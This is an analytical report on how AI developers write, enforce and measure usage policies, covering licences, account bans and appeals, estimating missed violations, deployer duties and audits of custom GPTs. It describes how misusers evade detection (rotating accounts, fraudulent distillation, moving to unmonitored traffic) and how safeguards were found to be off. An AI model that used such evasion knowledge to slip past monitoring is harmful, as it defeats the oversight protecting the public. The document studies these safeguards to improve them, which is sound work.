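In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the US legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley (2024) question whether courts would enforce the restrictions. At the time, AI companies had not yet asked a court to do so. Henderson and Lemley begin with copyright, which in the US protects works by human authors, whereas a model's weights and outputs come from an automated process. If copyright doesn't protect the weights and outputs, a developer cannot sue for infringement when someone uses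 them in a prohibited way.

The developer might instead sue under state law, for breach of contract or unfair competition. But federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state claims that amount to copyright protection under another name. Henderson and Lemley think this problem would remain even if the material were outside copyright altogether. Facts are also outside copyright, yet they fall within the scope of preemption when they form part of a literary work, and a court has dismissed unfair competition claims over an uncopyrightable database on this ground. They acknowledge that no court had directly decided whether the same applies to machine-generated text.

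In *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a licence that restricted commercial use of a database of telephone listings, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. The court reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to copyright, because a contract restricts only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright restricts everyone. On this view, a developer could sue a customer who accepted its terms even if copyright does not protect the model's weights. The reasoning is much less help against someone who obtained the weights from another person and never agreed to the terms.

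The dispute matters most for open-weight models. A developer that hosts its own model can refuse service to a violator whatever the copyright status of the weights, but one that has released the weights has little recourse except the licence. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025), courts had not tested such clauses by May 2025. A risk case that relies on being able to sue someone over a released model therefore depends on an untested legal claim.

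### Shifting liability is not lowering harm

A developer's terms can reduce its liability without making anyone safer. Suppose a model contributes to 100 incidents a year that each cost the victim $10,000, and the developer would otherwise be liable for the full $1 million. If the terms shift 80% of that to deployers, the developer's expected cost falls to $200,000, but there are still 100 incidents. The company's lawyers may reasonably say its risk has fallen. In a risk case, however, risk means expected harm to people, so the shift counts only if it changes what somebody does.

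Shifting liability to the deployer could raise or lower the risk of harm, depending largely on whether the deployer can do anything to prevent or limit it. A deployer that expects to pay for medical errors has a reason to hire a clinician, and it may be better placed than the developer to prevent those errors. But the developer has less reason to spend money on safeguards once someone else bears the cost.

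*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analysed the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat as they apply to a customer in the EU. Two people independently answered 59 questions about each service's terms, such as what the service promised and who was responsible for its outputs, and resolved disagreements with an adjudicator.

All six services disclaimed warranties and gave no assurance of accuracy. They made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's rules, and users who failed could lose their accounts. Yet the services gave users no information about how the model worked and no control over it, so users could not correct the fault that led to a harmful answer. Pandit and colleagues conclude that consumers carry responsibilities they cannot fulfil, and argue that the terms may be unfair under EU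 consumer law.

Business customers sometimes get better terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a promise to cover API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, with some exclusions. The promise shifts liability from the customer to the developer, but it doesn't change the number of infringing outputs unless one of them takes more care as a result.

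The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine shows how a company can use its usage policy as a defence after harm has occurred. Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In its answer to the suit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and argued that he had misused the product. It cited terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, as well as a clause limiting its liability.

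These terms may bear on who is legally responsible, but they are poor evidence that the rules reduce harm, because the defence relies on a user having broken the rules, which means the rules did not stop that user. Klyman had raised this problem the year before, arguing that holding users responsible may make sense for people who maliciously spread self-harm content, but not for vulnerable people who turn to a model for help. To claim that it protects these vulnerable users, a developer would need evidence about its age checks, the model's responses and its handling of users in crisis, which a court's decision on the liability clause would not provide.

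### Restrictions on open-weight models

When a developer releases a model's weights, it has to put its usage rules in the licence or in documents that accompany the files. Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) spread quickly on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that 0.54% of the site's model repositories used an OpenRAIL licence, a common type of RAIL, in September 2022. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) reports that by January 2024, RAILs accounted for 24.0% of the roughly 174,000 repositories that had a licence. The later figure excludes repositories without a licence, but that can hardly explain so large an increase.

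Usage restrictions are still the exception among the most popular models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 106 (21.2%) mentioned a usage policy in their model cards. Most of these 106 had custom licences that contained the policy, and the rest were versions of Google's Gemma, whose policy is separate from its licence. Of the 500 models, 61.4% used permissive open-source licences, which let people use a model for almost any purpose.

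The 21.2% excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up another 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen but does not refer to it in the model cards or licences, so someone who downloads a Qwen model from Hugging Face could read everything that comes with it and never learn that the policy exists. A developer that publishes its rules this way should assume that they reach very few downstream users.

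Alibaba's usage policy also conflicts with Apache 2.0, the standard licence that covers most Qwen models as well as MPT-30B. Chae and colleagues argue that this licence grants such broad and unconditional rights that it leaves no room for a separate ban on particular uses. Someone who broke Alibaba's policy could reply that the licence gave them permission. Chae and colleagues propose licences written for open-weight models, with the usage policy included. This would remove the contradiction and give users better notice, but the developer still could not see what people did with the weights.

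Some developers restrict the use of some models but not others. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* gives the example of DeepSeek, which attached use restrictions to its V3 model and then released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion began with restrictions, switched to an open-source licence and later reintroduced restrictions. A user may be able to avoid the restrictions on one model by choosing another from the same developer.

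### Licence drift

Even a well-drafted licence's restrictions can be lost when people build on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models into 140,000 GitHub projects. When developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses and released the result under permissive terms 35.5% of the time. This change is known as licence drift.

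The 35.5% figure is for restrictive clauses, which can concern matters other than harmful use, so it does not measure how many usage policies disappear. Dropping a clause does not necessarily cancel it in law, but the next user will probably not see it. Losses can also build up along a chain of handovers. If each restriction had a 35.5% chance of disappearing at each of two handovers, about 42% would reach the final user.

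Models can also lose restrictions when people adapt them into other models, even if the licence requires people to pass the restrictions on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the models they were based on. Gemma's licence prohibits certain uses, including sexually explicit chatbots, and requires anyone who shares the model or an adapted version to include a copy of the agreement. When the licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions.

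Much of this may be carelessness, which software could help correct. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that compares almost 200 licence clauses and, by their estimate, can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts they found in applications. A hosting site could run such a tool on every model upload. This would restore the text of the rules, but its effect on harm would depend on how many of the newly informed users complied.

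Usage policies are hard to enforce against users who have no intention of complying. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's policy banned military uses. The company responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to that policy, and it played down the importance of a single outdated model. It could not withdraw the weights, and a lawsuit against a foreign army's research institutes had little prospect of success.

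A few days later, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors, despite its general ban on military use. The ban could influence American defence companies, which have legal departments and can be sued in American courts, but it had no apparent effect on the researchers whose use Meta objected to. A developer that counted on this ban to keep its model from hostile armed forces would be relying on the group least likely to obey it.

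### The case for restrictive licences

Restrictions on open-weight models still have some value. Klyman points out that most users are not bad actors and may follow a policy even if nobody enforces it. A risk assessment can therefore give the restrictions some credit, but only for users who would otherwise have done something harmful, such as a company that drops its plan to release a medical chatbot after its lawyers read the licence.

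Shared licences can also make restrictions on use a norm. By 2024, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence, so developers who adapted Llama were passing the same list of prohibited uses to their own users. If companies come to expect those restrictions, they may follow them even when a model's licence has none. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, and the shift towards permissive licences suggests that any such norm is far from universal.

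A licence can have a more direct effect when it gives a hosting site grounds to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. To explain a removal, the site's staff cited a section of the licence for the project the model was based on. The host could act without anyone going to court, whether or not the model's creator had paid attention to the licence.

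The same case shows why a developer should be careful about counting such removals as reduced harm. A licence can justify taking down a politically embarrassing model as easily as a dangerous one. Hugging Face's public list of takedown requests from governments and companies had only 10 entries by November 2023, although that list would not include models its staff removed on their own initiative. Removal makes a model harder to find, which may stop a casual user, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them.

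## Finding violations and acting on them

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can examine requests as they arrive, work out who is behind them and close the account, but it misses some violations at each step. If software flags 60% of violations and human reviewers confirm 80% of those, the developer acts on only 48%.

### From flag to sanction

Enforcement usually starts with software. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, versions of Claude that the company has instructed or trained to detect specific types of violation. Several can run at once while a conversation continues. On its own products, Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

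Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated statement, explains what happens after a flag. The company keeps metrics on users and customers who break its policy and sets thresholds that trigger automatic action or human review. A violation can go unaddressed if no classifier covers it or if the account stays below the threshold.

Human reviewers decide the unclear cases and check the software's work. Developers need them because violations are rare, so even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent conversations. Suppose 100,000 out of 100 million conversations break the policy, and a classifier catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It would flag 90,000 violations and 999,000 innocent conversations, so about 92% of its flags would be mistakes. A developer with too few reviewers to check all the flags has to raise the classifier's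 threshold, which causes it to miss more violations.

Reviewers also have to recognise when users disguise their purpose. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a platform that presented itself as a defence against disinformation but managed about 1,000 fake social media accounts and used them to influence politics in Malaysia.

After confirming a violation, investigators look for other accounts that belong to the same person or group. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news, so closing only one would have achieved little. Links between accounts are easier to find when operators are careless. Users working for Iranian state bodies hid their location from Anthropic, then named their institutions in conversations with Claude. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group that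 used ChatGPT to polish work reports discussing the group's own operational security.

Some investigations begin with an outside tip. Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian activity abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a group of scammers in Cambodia. Such cooperation is valuable, but in both cases the developer's own systems had apparently not alerted investigators to the operation.

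The developer then chooses a sanction. Anthropic may warn users, suspend them or end their access, and Klyman notes that some policies also let a developer limit the number of requests. A sanction can punish the wrong party. In a case from the September report, criminals stole a company's key to Claude and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account would have punished the company, which was itself a victim, and the thieves would have looked for another key.

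Developers do not always tell users that a safeguard has affected them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported in June that Anthropic would start notifying people when it rejected or downgraded a request on national security grounds. Such a notice lets innocent users object and helps careless users learn the rule, but it also shows determined violators which requests attract attention.

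Banned users can appeal, and Anthropic publishes how many do and how many succeed. No AI Lockout, a campaign against such bans, complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence". An appeal can correct a reviewer's mistake, but it can also restore a violator's access if their story is convincing.

The last step is to tell the authorities. Anthropic sends reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Anthropic and OpenAI also say they share intelligence on some other operations with authorities and industry partners. These disclosures show that a developer passed on information, but rarely whether the police opened a case or made an arrest. A referral could prevent much more harm than a ban if it leads to an arrest, but it prevents none if nobody follows it up.

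### Bans, appeals and disrupted operations

The most detailed regular figures come from Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026). The table combines figures from its July 2026 update with those from the editions of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
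| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic does not explain the increase, which could reflect more users, more misuse, better detection or more mistakes. The success rate of appeals tripled over the same period. This suggests mistakes account for some of the rise, although Anthropic may also have become more lenient in judging appeals.

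Many of the bans may have little to do with harmful use. The August 2025 edition listed only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban. Since January 2026, the list has also included breaches of the consumer and commercial terms and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. Someone who used Claude for ordinary office work from an unsupported country could therefore be among the 11.4 million. Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason, so a risk case about weapons or fraud cannot use the total.

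The child safety figures show that a change in detection can change a count. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. In the first half of 2026 it submitted 15,079 reports, though a report may not be the same unit as a piece of content. During this time it added a classifier for abuse images that are not in any database, and 2,018 of the 2026 reports came from that classifier. Users may have uploaded such images before, but a system that only matched known images could not have found them.

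Threat reports count operations rather than accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, whose activities included scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers the previous eight months and seven areas of harm, with nine case studies on influence operations alone. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical misuse. The reports are therefore good evidence that developers can find sophisticated operations, but not of how often they find them.

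### A network of 70 local news sites

In one case detailed in the September report, a French digital advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms on six continents. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Some articles were original, and others were real news stories Claude had rewritten with a political slant. About 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them.

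Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence to clients, because the sites supported different political sides in different countries. It says it found the Claude account through its investigations into influence operations in the region, which suggests that a classifier did not catch the individual articles. A classifier could easily miss them, because a request to rewrite a news story looks much like ordinary editorial work. Investigators identified the sites by their shared hosting, which also let them trace all 70 to a single account.

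Anthropic gives no date for the ban, so the length of the operation can only be estimated. The agency registered the websites within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the fake commenters' accounts date from June and July 2025. On 11 September 2025, the sites published near-identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If the ban fell in that period, it came between 11 weeks and almost a year after those articles appeared.

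It is also unclear when Anthropic noticed the operation. In the report, Anthropic writes that "we detected signs" of coordination on 11 September. If investigators saw the articles that day, Anthropic took at least 11 weeks to act, a delay that a developer would fix with faster decisions. If they found the articles later and noted the date, the operation may have gone unnoticed for much of that time, and the fix would be better detection.

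Anthropic says that it disrupted the operation early, before it could build an authentic audience. Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement, so "early" is reasonable if harm depends on readers. It is less convincing if the articles could also do harm by raising the sites' standing with search engines, as the agency designed them to do. Search Engine Journal points out that Anthropic does not say whether this worked.

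The low engagement also makes it hard to show that the ban prevented much harm. It may have prevented a lot if the sites were about to find readers, but little if they never would have. The ban did not remove the 8,913 articles, because Anthropic controls access to Claude but not the websites. Anthropic published technical details that would help other companies identify the network, and any further reduction in harm depended on those companies using them.

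### Why a count of bans is not a measure of effect

The main problem with a count of bans is that it leaves out the violations the developer missed. Suppose that 100,000 accounts break a developer's rules in one year and it bans half of them. The next year, 1 million accounts break the rules and it bans 10%. The number of violators left unbanned has risen from 50,000 to 900,000, but this might look like progress in a risk case that counts only bans, because bans have doubled from 50,000 to 100,000.

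A fall in the number of detected violations is also ambiguous. A credible threat of suspension may have deterred people, or violators may have learned to avoid detection. To tell these apart, the developer needs an estimate of all violations, including those it missed.

A developer can't learn much about the violators it missed by studying the ones it caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used what it learned to improve its detection. The study helps find people who behave like the users of those accounts, but it helps much less with attackers whose behaviour neither the software nor the investigators recognised, because they were never in the sample.

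The number of accounts banned is also a poor measure of the number of people banned. One person was behind the 29 accounts in Bangladesh, but banning them could add 29 to the total. A developer could also ban thousands of accounts that contribute almost no harm and miss one that contributes most of it.

### Estimating what enforcement misses

A developer could estimate its detection rate by planting test violations. Staff or outside testers would open ordinary-looking accounts, break the policy in agreed ways and record which accounts the developer acted on. If it acted on 120 of 200, the estimated rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. This would test the whole process, including the reviewers, rather than a classifier alone, provided the reviewers did not know which accounts were tests.

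Planted tests cover only the tactics the testers think of. The 60% figure would therefore be a reasonable estimate for users who behave like the testers, but is probably too high for those who work harder to avoid detection.

Random sampling of real traffic avoids this problem. Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations in a month and confirms 6,000 violations. Reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations that the software did not flag and find 5 violations. That is 1 in 2,000, which implies about 5,000 missed violations across the month. The detection rate would be 6,000 out of 11,000, or about 55%.

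The uncertainty is large because the estimate rests on only 5 cases. The standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 1,600 to 11,700 for missed violations and from 34% to 79% for the detection rate. The developer could narrow these ranges by reading a larger sample, or by reading more of the conversations that came close to triggering a flag, as long as it adjusts for the oversampling.

Sampling works badly for the rarest and most serious misuse. If the reviewers found no attempt to build a weapon in 10,000 conversations, there could still be as many as 3,000 such attempts in the month. The reviewers may also fail to recognise a violation that a user has spread across several accounts. Planted tests and targeted investigations are likely to provide better evidence in these cases.

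A third useful figure is the time from the first violation to the sanction, because harm builds up at different speeds. The news sites would have needed months to attract readers, if they ever attracted any. One group of hackers in the September report went from first access to mass data theft within hours. A ban after three days might prevent most of the harm from the news sites but almost none of the harm from the hackers.

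To measure this delay, a developer has to search an account's records for the first violation rather than count from the first flag. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, an operation that ran for six months could appear to have started last month. The average delay will also look shorter than it is if it leaves out violators whom nobody has caught yet.

The fourth figure is the share of sanctioned users who return. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again and has built detection to catch such attempts. The measured share is a minimum, because a developer counts any returning user it fails to recognise as a new customer. Planted tests could also help estimate how many it misses, if testers tried to return after a ban.

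Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives none of these four figures. Publishing them in full might help violators work out their chances of getting caught, but a developer could share the exact results with an auditor and publish only a range.

### Users who come back

Evidence on returning users comes mostly from individual cases. Anthropic described the largest in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), where it accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Developers commonly and legitimately use this technique, called distillation, on their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to use it on Claude. According to Anthropic, the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

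That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so losing a single account would have had very little effect on the companies. Anthropic does not say how many of the accounts replaced ones it had already banned, so the return rate cannot be calculated from this case. But the case does show that an organisation with money and staff can obtain enough accounts that individual bans barely hinder it. For such organisations, a risk case should use a return rate close to 1 unless the developer can show that it has shut out the whole organisation.

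Illicit distillation continued after it was publicized. The September report mentions a case involving one of Anthropic's most capable models, although a different group may have been responsible.

Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. According to the blog post *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), Anthropic began asking some personal users for a photo ID and a selfie in July when it suspected abuse or an underage user. Anthropic can then ban the person instead of the email address. According to the post, the checks do not apply to corporate customers or API users, so they would not stop a banned user who returned as a business.

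Some banned actors may not need to return, because they can use other companies' models. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption and used it to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. A ban by one developer may therefore interrupt such a group only briefly.

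### What investigators cannot see

All four measurements depend on access to evidence, which some customers' arrangements restrict. When a business has zero data retention, investigators cannot later reconstruct what its account did. Models on cloud platforms and in customer-controlled storage raise similar difficulties. The image matching that produced most of Anthropic's reports to NCMEC covers only the company's own products.

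Suppose a developer detects 60% of violations in the traffic it can examine and none in the rest. If 30% of violations occur in traffic it cannot examine, its overall detection rate is 42%. If stricter enforcement drives violators towards that traffic until it accounts for half of all violations, the overall rate falls to 30%, although the developer would still measure 60% in its own logs.

A gap can also exist in traffic that a developer could easily monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months, until April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, though this does not mean that anyone sought help with a weapon. A detection rate measured on ordinary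 customers would not have applied to this group, so a developer needs to check which traffic its safeguards cover.

Developers also cannot see what happens after a model gives its answer. Anthropic says that it can no longer see an influence operation once the operation goes live, and it then turns to public reporting and data from other companies.

### What strict enforcement costs

A developer could catch more violators by banning people on weaker evidence, but it would also ban more innocent users. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, which gives a rough minimum for the number of mistaken bans. The true number could be far higher, because only about one appeal was filed for every 29 bans. If the 10.6% success rate of appeals matched the error rate across all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million would be wrong. That estimate is probably too high, since people with a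 good case are more likely to appeal than the owners of throwaway accounts.

These mistakes harm safety as well as the people involved. A hospital that loses access may have to switch suddenly to a worse tool or work without one. Companies that come to see bans as arbitrary also have less reason to follow the rules carefully, because they no longer expect compliance to protect their accounts.

Closer monitoring reduces privacy. To catch an operation that looks harmless one request at a time, a developer has to keep conversations for longer and sometimes have staff read them. People discuss their health and legal problems with chatbots, and most of them have done nothing wrong. Identity checks add passports and photographs to the records a thief could steal. According to the blog post on Anthropic's checks, the company now allows itself to share personal information and conversations with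 the police on a "good faith belief", whereas it previously required a formal legal demand. Quicker sharing could help in an emergency, but users lose a safeguard against mistaken requests.

Enforcement can also affect researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour, because their work can look identical to misuse. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers with usage policies, none of which had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. Without that promise, a researcher who finds a way round a safeguard risks losing the account needed to study it. Strict enforcement against these researchers may raise a developer's ban count while reducing what it learns about its own weaknesses.

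### How much developers disclose about enforcement

Outsiders have had little information for judging how AI developers enforce their usage policies. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, a 2023 academic assessment of how much developers disclose, found that only 3 of 10 leading developers explained how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when they took action.

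The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may reflect stricter questions, since the researchers rewrote the indicators and raised the standard for several. Companies also cooperated less. Of those the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

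The 2025 edition has separate indicators for whether a developer discloses its enforcement methods and whether it publishes enforcement statistics. To make room, Wan and colleagues dropped earlier questions about whether developers justify their decisions to users and allow appeals. They also added indicators on reporting misuse incidents and on safe harbours for researchers.

These changes encourage developers to publish numbers, but not necessarily the most useful ones. None of the 100 indicators, as Wan and colleagues define them, covers what share of violations a developer finds or how quickly it acts on them. A company could do well on the statistics question by publishing its total number of bans, without revealing either. Wan and colleagues also found that companies were especially secretive about how much people use their models and for what, so outsiders cannot compare the number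 of bans with the amount of use.

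## Passing obligations down to deployers

Deployers, the companies that build products on a model, can often see what happens to its answers when the developer cannot. Developers therefore ask them to prevent some of the harm, for example by having a professional check the output or by keeping children off a service. A risk case that counts these measures as mitigation relies on organisations that the developer does not manage and may know little about.

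### What a developer hands over

A flow-down clause makes a deployer answerable for its users' conduct as well as its own, to an extent that depends on the wording. Anthropic's 2024 terms called for "reasonable efforts", which a software firm might satisfy by copying the rules into its own contracts and acting on complaints. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* now state that a customer and its users may use the service only in compliance with the usage policy. Under that wording, a deployer could be in breach because of a user's actions even if it had tried hard to prevent them.

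ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an entry in an archive of companies' contracts, quotes another clause, in which the customer promises to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims over uses that violate the policy, including uses by the customer's own users, and to pay any resulting judgment. This gives a deployer a reason to police its users if it expects someone to sue.

Some duties are easier to check than others. Disclosure is the easiest, because a tester can open the product and look for the notice. Anthropic requires a notice for high-risk advice and decisions, although the deployer need not name Claude. Age limits are harder to check because the deployer may know only the birth date a user typed in, and the developer may not know even that. Human review is even harder to check because the developer can't see it happen.

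Incident reporting depends on deployers, who have the most to lose from a report. Anthropic's usage policy asks people to "please notify us" of harmful outputs but does not require them to. A developer that receives few reports therefore cannot tell whether its deployers have few incidents or do not report them.

### From the contract to the clinic

In the symptom checker example, Anthropic's contract is with the software firm, but the review has to take place in the clinic. The duty to review can fail at four points between the contract and the review itself.

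The clinic may not know about the human review rule, because the software firm might never have passed it on or might have passed on an old version. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* notes that vendors often keep the details of human review in a separate policy because they can change a policy on their own, while changing the contract requires both sides to agree. A company that built an internal hiring tool under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which did not require review for such tools, may still think it is exempt.

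A clinic that knows the rule may be unable to follow it. If the software sends its advice straight to a patient's phone, no clinician can review it first, and the clinic cannot add that step unless the software firm redesigns the product.

The review may also cost too much. Reviewing 200 recommendations a day at three minutes each takes ten hours of a clinician's time. That could cancel out the savings that led the clinic to buy the software, so the clinic has a reason to cut each review to ten seconds. A clinician's name would still be on every recommendation, but the developer's evidence about how many errors clinicians catch would no longer apply.

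Finally, the clinic may assume the developer has already handled the risk. A doctor who knows that Anthropic tests its models might reasonably expect dangerous advice to be rare, and check less carefully. Anthropic may accept a higher error rate in the model because it expects doctors to check.

These losses multiply. Suppose that clinics accounting for 85% of errors know the rule, 80% of those can follow it, 70% of those pay for it, and 85% of those take it seriously. Together, these fairly high rates leave compliance at about 40%, the same as in the original clinician example. Better notice alone would raise compliance only to about 48%, even if it reached every clinic.

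### The case for counting deployers' work

A good reason to count deployers' work despite these failures is that the deployer can often prevent harm at lower cost than anyone else. Lawyers and economists, following Guido Calabresi, call such a party the cheapest cost avoider. A clinician can open a patient's record and see that she is pregnant or already takes a drug that interacts with the one the model suggests. The developer has no access to the record, so it would have to provide safeguards for every possible patient.

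A risk assessment that gives no credit for deployers' review could lead the developer to block useful applications. Suppose a model gives 10,000 dosage recommendations a year, of which 100 are dangerous, and clinicians reliably catch 90 of those. Only 10 dangerous recommendations reach patients, but an assessment that ignores the review would count all 100. If that is more than the developer will accept, it may block dosage questions altogether, and clinics would lose 9,900 sound recommendations a year even though their review had already removed most of the risk.

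*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) raises a similar concern about companies that modify a model by training it further or building software around it. The original developer is unlikely to have the staff or the sector knowledge to adapt its model to every field. If the law holds it responsible for whatever others do with the model, it may forbid modifications outright or store chat logs for long periods to watch for them.

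Williams and colleagues give reasons to doubt the argument's assumption that the deployer knows enough to do the job. A company that modifies a model may know only part of how the developer built it, and may weaken its safeguards by accident. They cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless datasets made models less safe. For example, a software firm could fine-tune its symptom checker on good medical records and unknowingly make it more likely to answer dangerous requests. The developer also cannot foresee every change its customers might make.

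Hiring software presents a similar problem even when nobody modifies the model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with software developers and compliance staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They drew up a checklist for a system in which another company's model reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. They concluded that the system's builder may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, and that the employer may then struggle to oversee the system. They studied a design, not a product in use, so they did not measure how often this happens.

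The recruiter can readily judge whether shortlisted candidates suit the job, but is unlikely to notice a good candidate whom the model ranked last. If 500 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 shortlisted applications, nobody reviews the other 480. A developer could rely heavily on human review to prevent bad hires, but should rely on it very little to prevent unfair rejections unless the employer also checks a sample of the rejected applications.

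The deployer also needs a reason to comply. Williams and colleagues expect that some companies would ignore direct legal duties if they lacked the resources to comply or thought enforcement unlikely, and companies might ignore contractual duties for the same reasons. The number of companies makes enforcement difficult. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. If checking one customer took one working day, checking all of them would take 80 people about a year.

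Williams and colleagues propose that developers tell their customers which modifications are dangerous, and leave a margin in their safety cases for changes that go wrong. Governments would start with voluntary guidance for both developers and customers. They would add legal duties only for companies that knowingly alter a model's safeguards, or have some other reason to think they have made it unacceptably dangerous. Those companies would have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with the risk.

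The proposal does not cover a clinic that uses the software without modifying it. The software firm would still have to tell the clinic what the reviewer should look for, but no one in this scheme would check that the firm had done so.

### What audits of custom chatbots found

The most detailed measurements of compliance by people who build on a model come from OpenAI's GPT Store. Builders there publish custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing instructions and, if they want, adding documents or links to other services. They do not change the underlying model. OpenAI reviews each GPT before publication, using both software and human reviewers. Its rules banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, yet *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search for "girlfriend" brought up several.

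Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues tested compliance on a larger scale in *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025). They searched the store for 15 keywords connected with romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and successfully tested 782 GPTs. For each GPT, OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote five direct requests to break the relevant rule, such as by providing a tool to monitor someone without their consent. GPT-4o then judged the replies, and its verdicts matched a human's 97.5% of the time in a check on 40 replies.

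A GPT failed if any of its five replies broke the rule, and 58.7% of GPTs failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately looked where violations were likely, so these figures do not estimate the violation rate across the whole store. The test checked only whether a GPT would break a rule on request, so a study aid that wrote one essay for the testers counted as a failure even if no student had ever asked it to. But the testers used no tricks and held no long conversations, so some GPTs that passed might fail in ordinary use.

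The researchers then gave the same requests to the ordinary versions of ChatGPT. Of the 688 sets of requests they could repeat, GPT-4 failed 52.6%, compared with 55.5% for the custom GPTs. Most of the failures therefore came from OpenAI's own model, and the builders had not corrected them. The good result for cybersecurity may also be due more to the model's training than to the builders' care. A developer that credited that result to its deployers could be counting its own safeguard twice.

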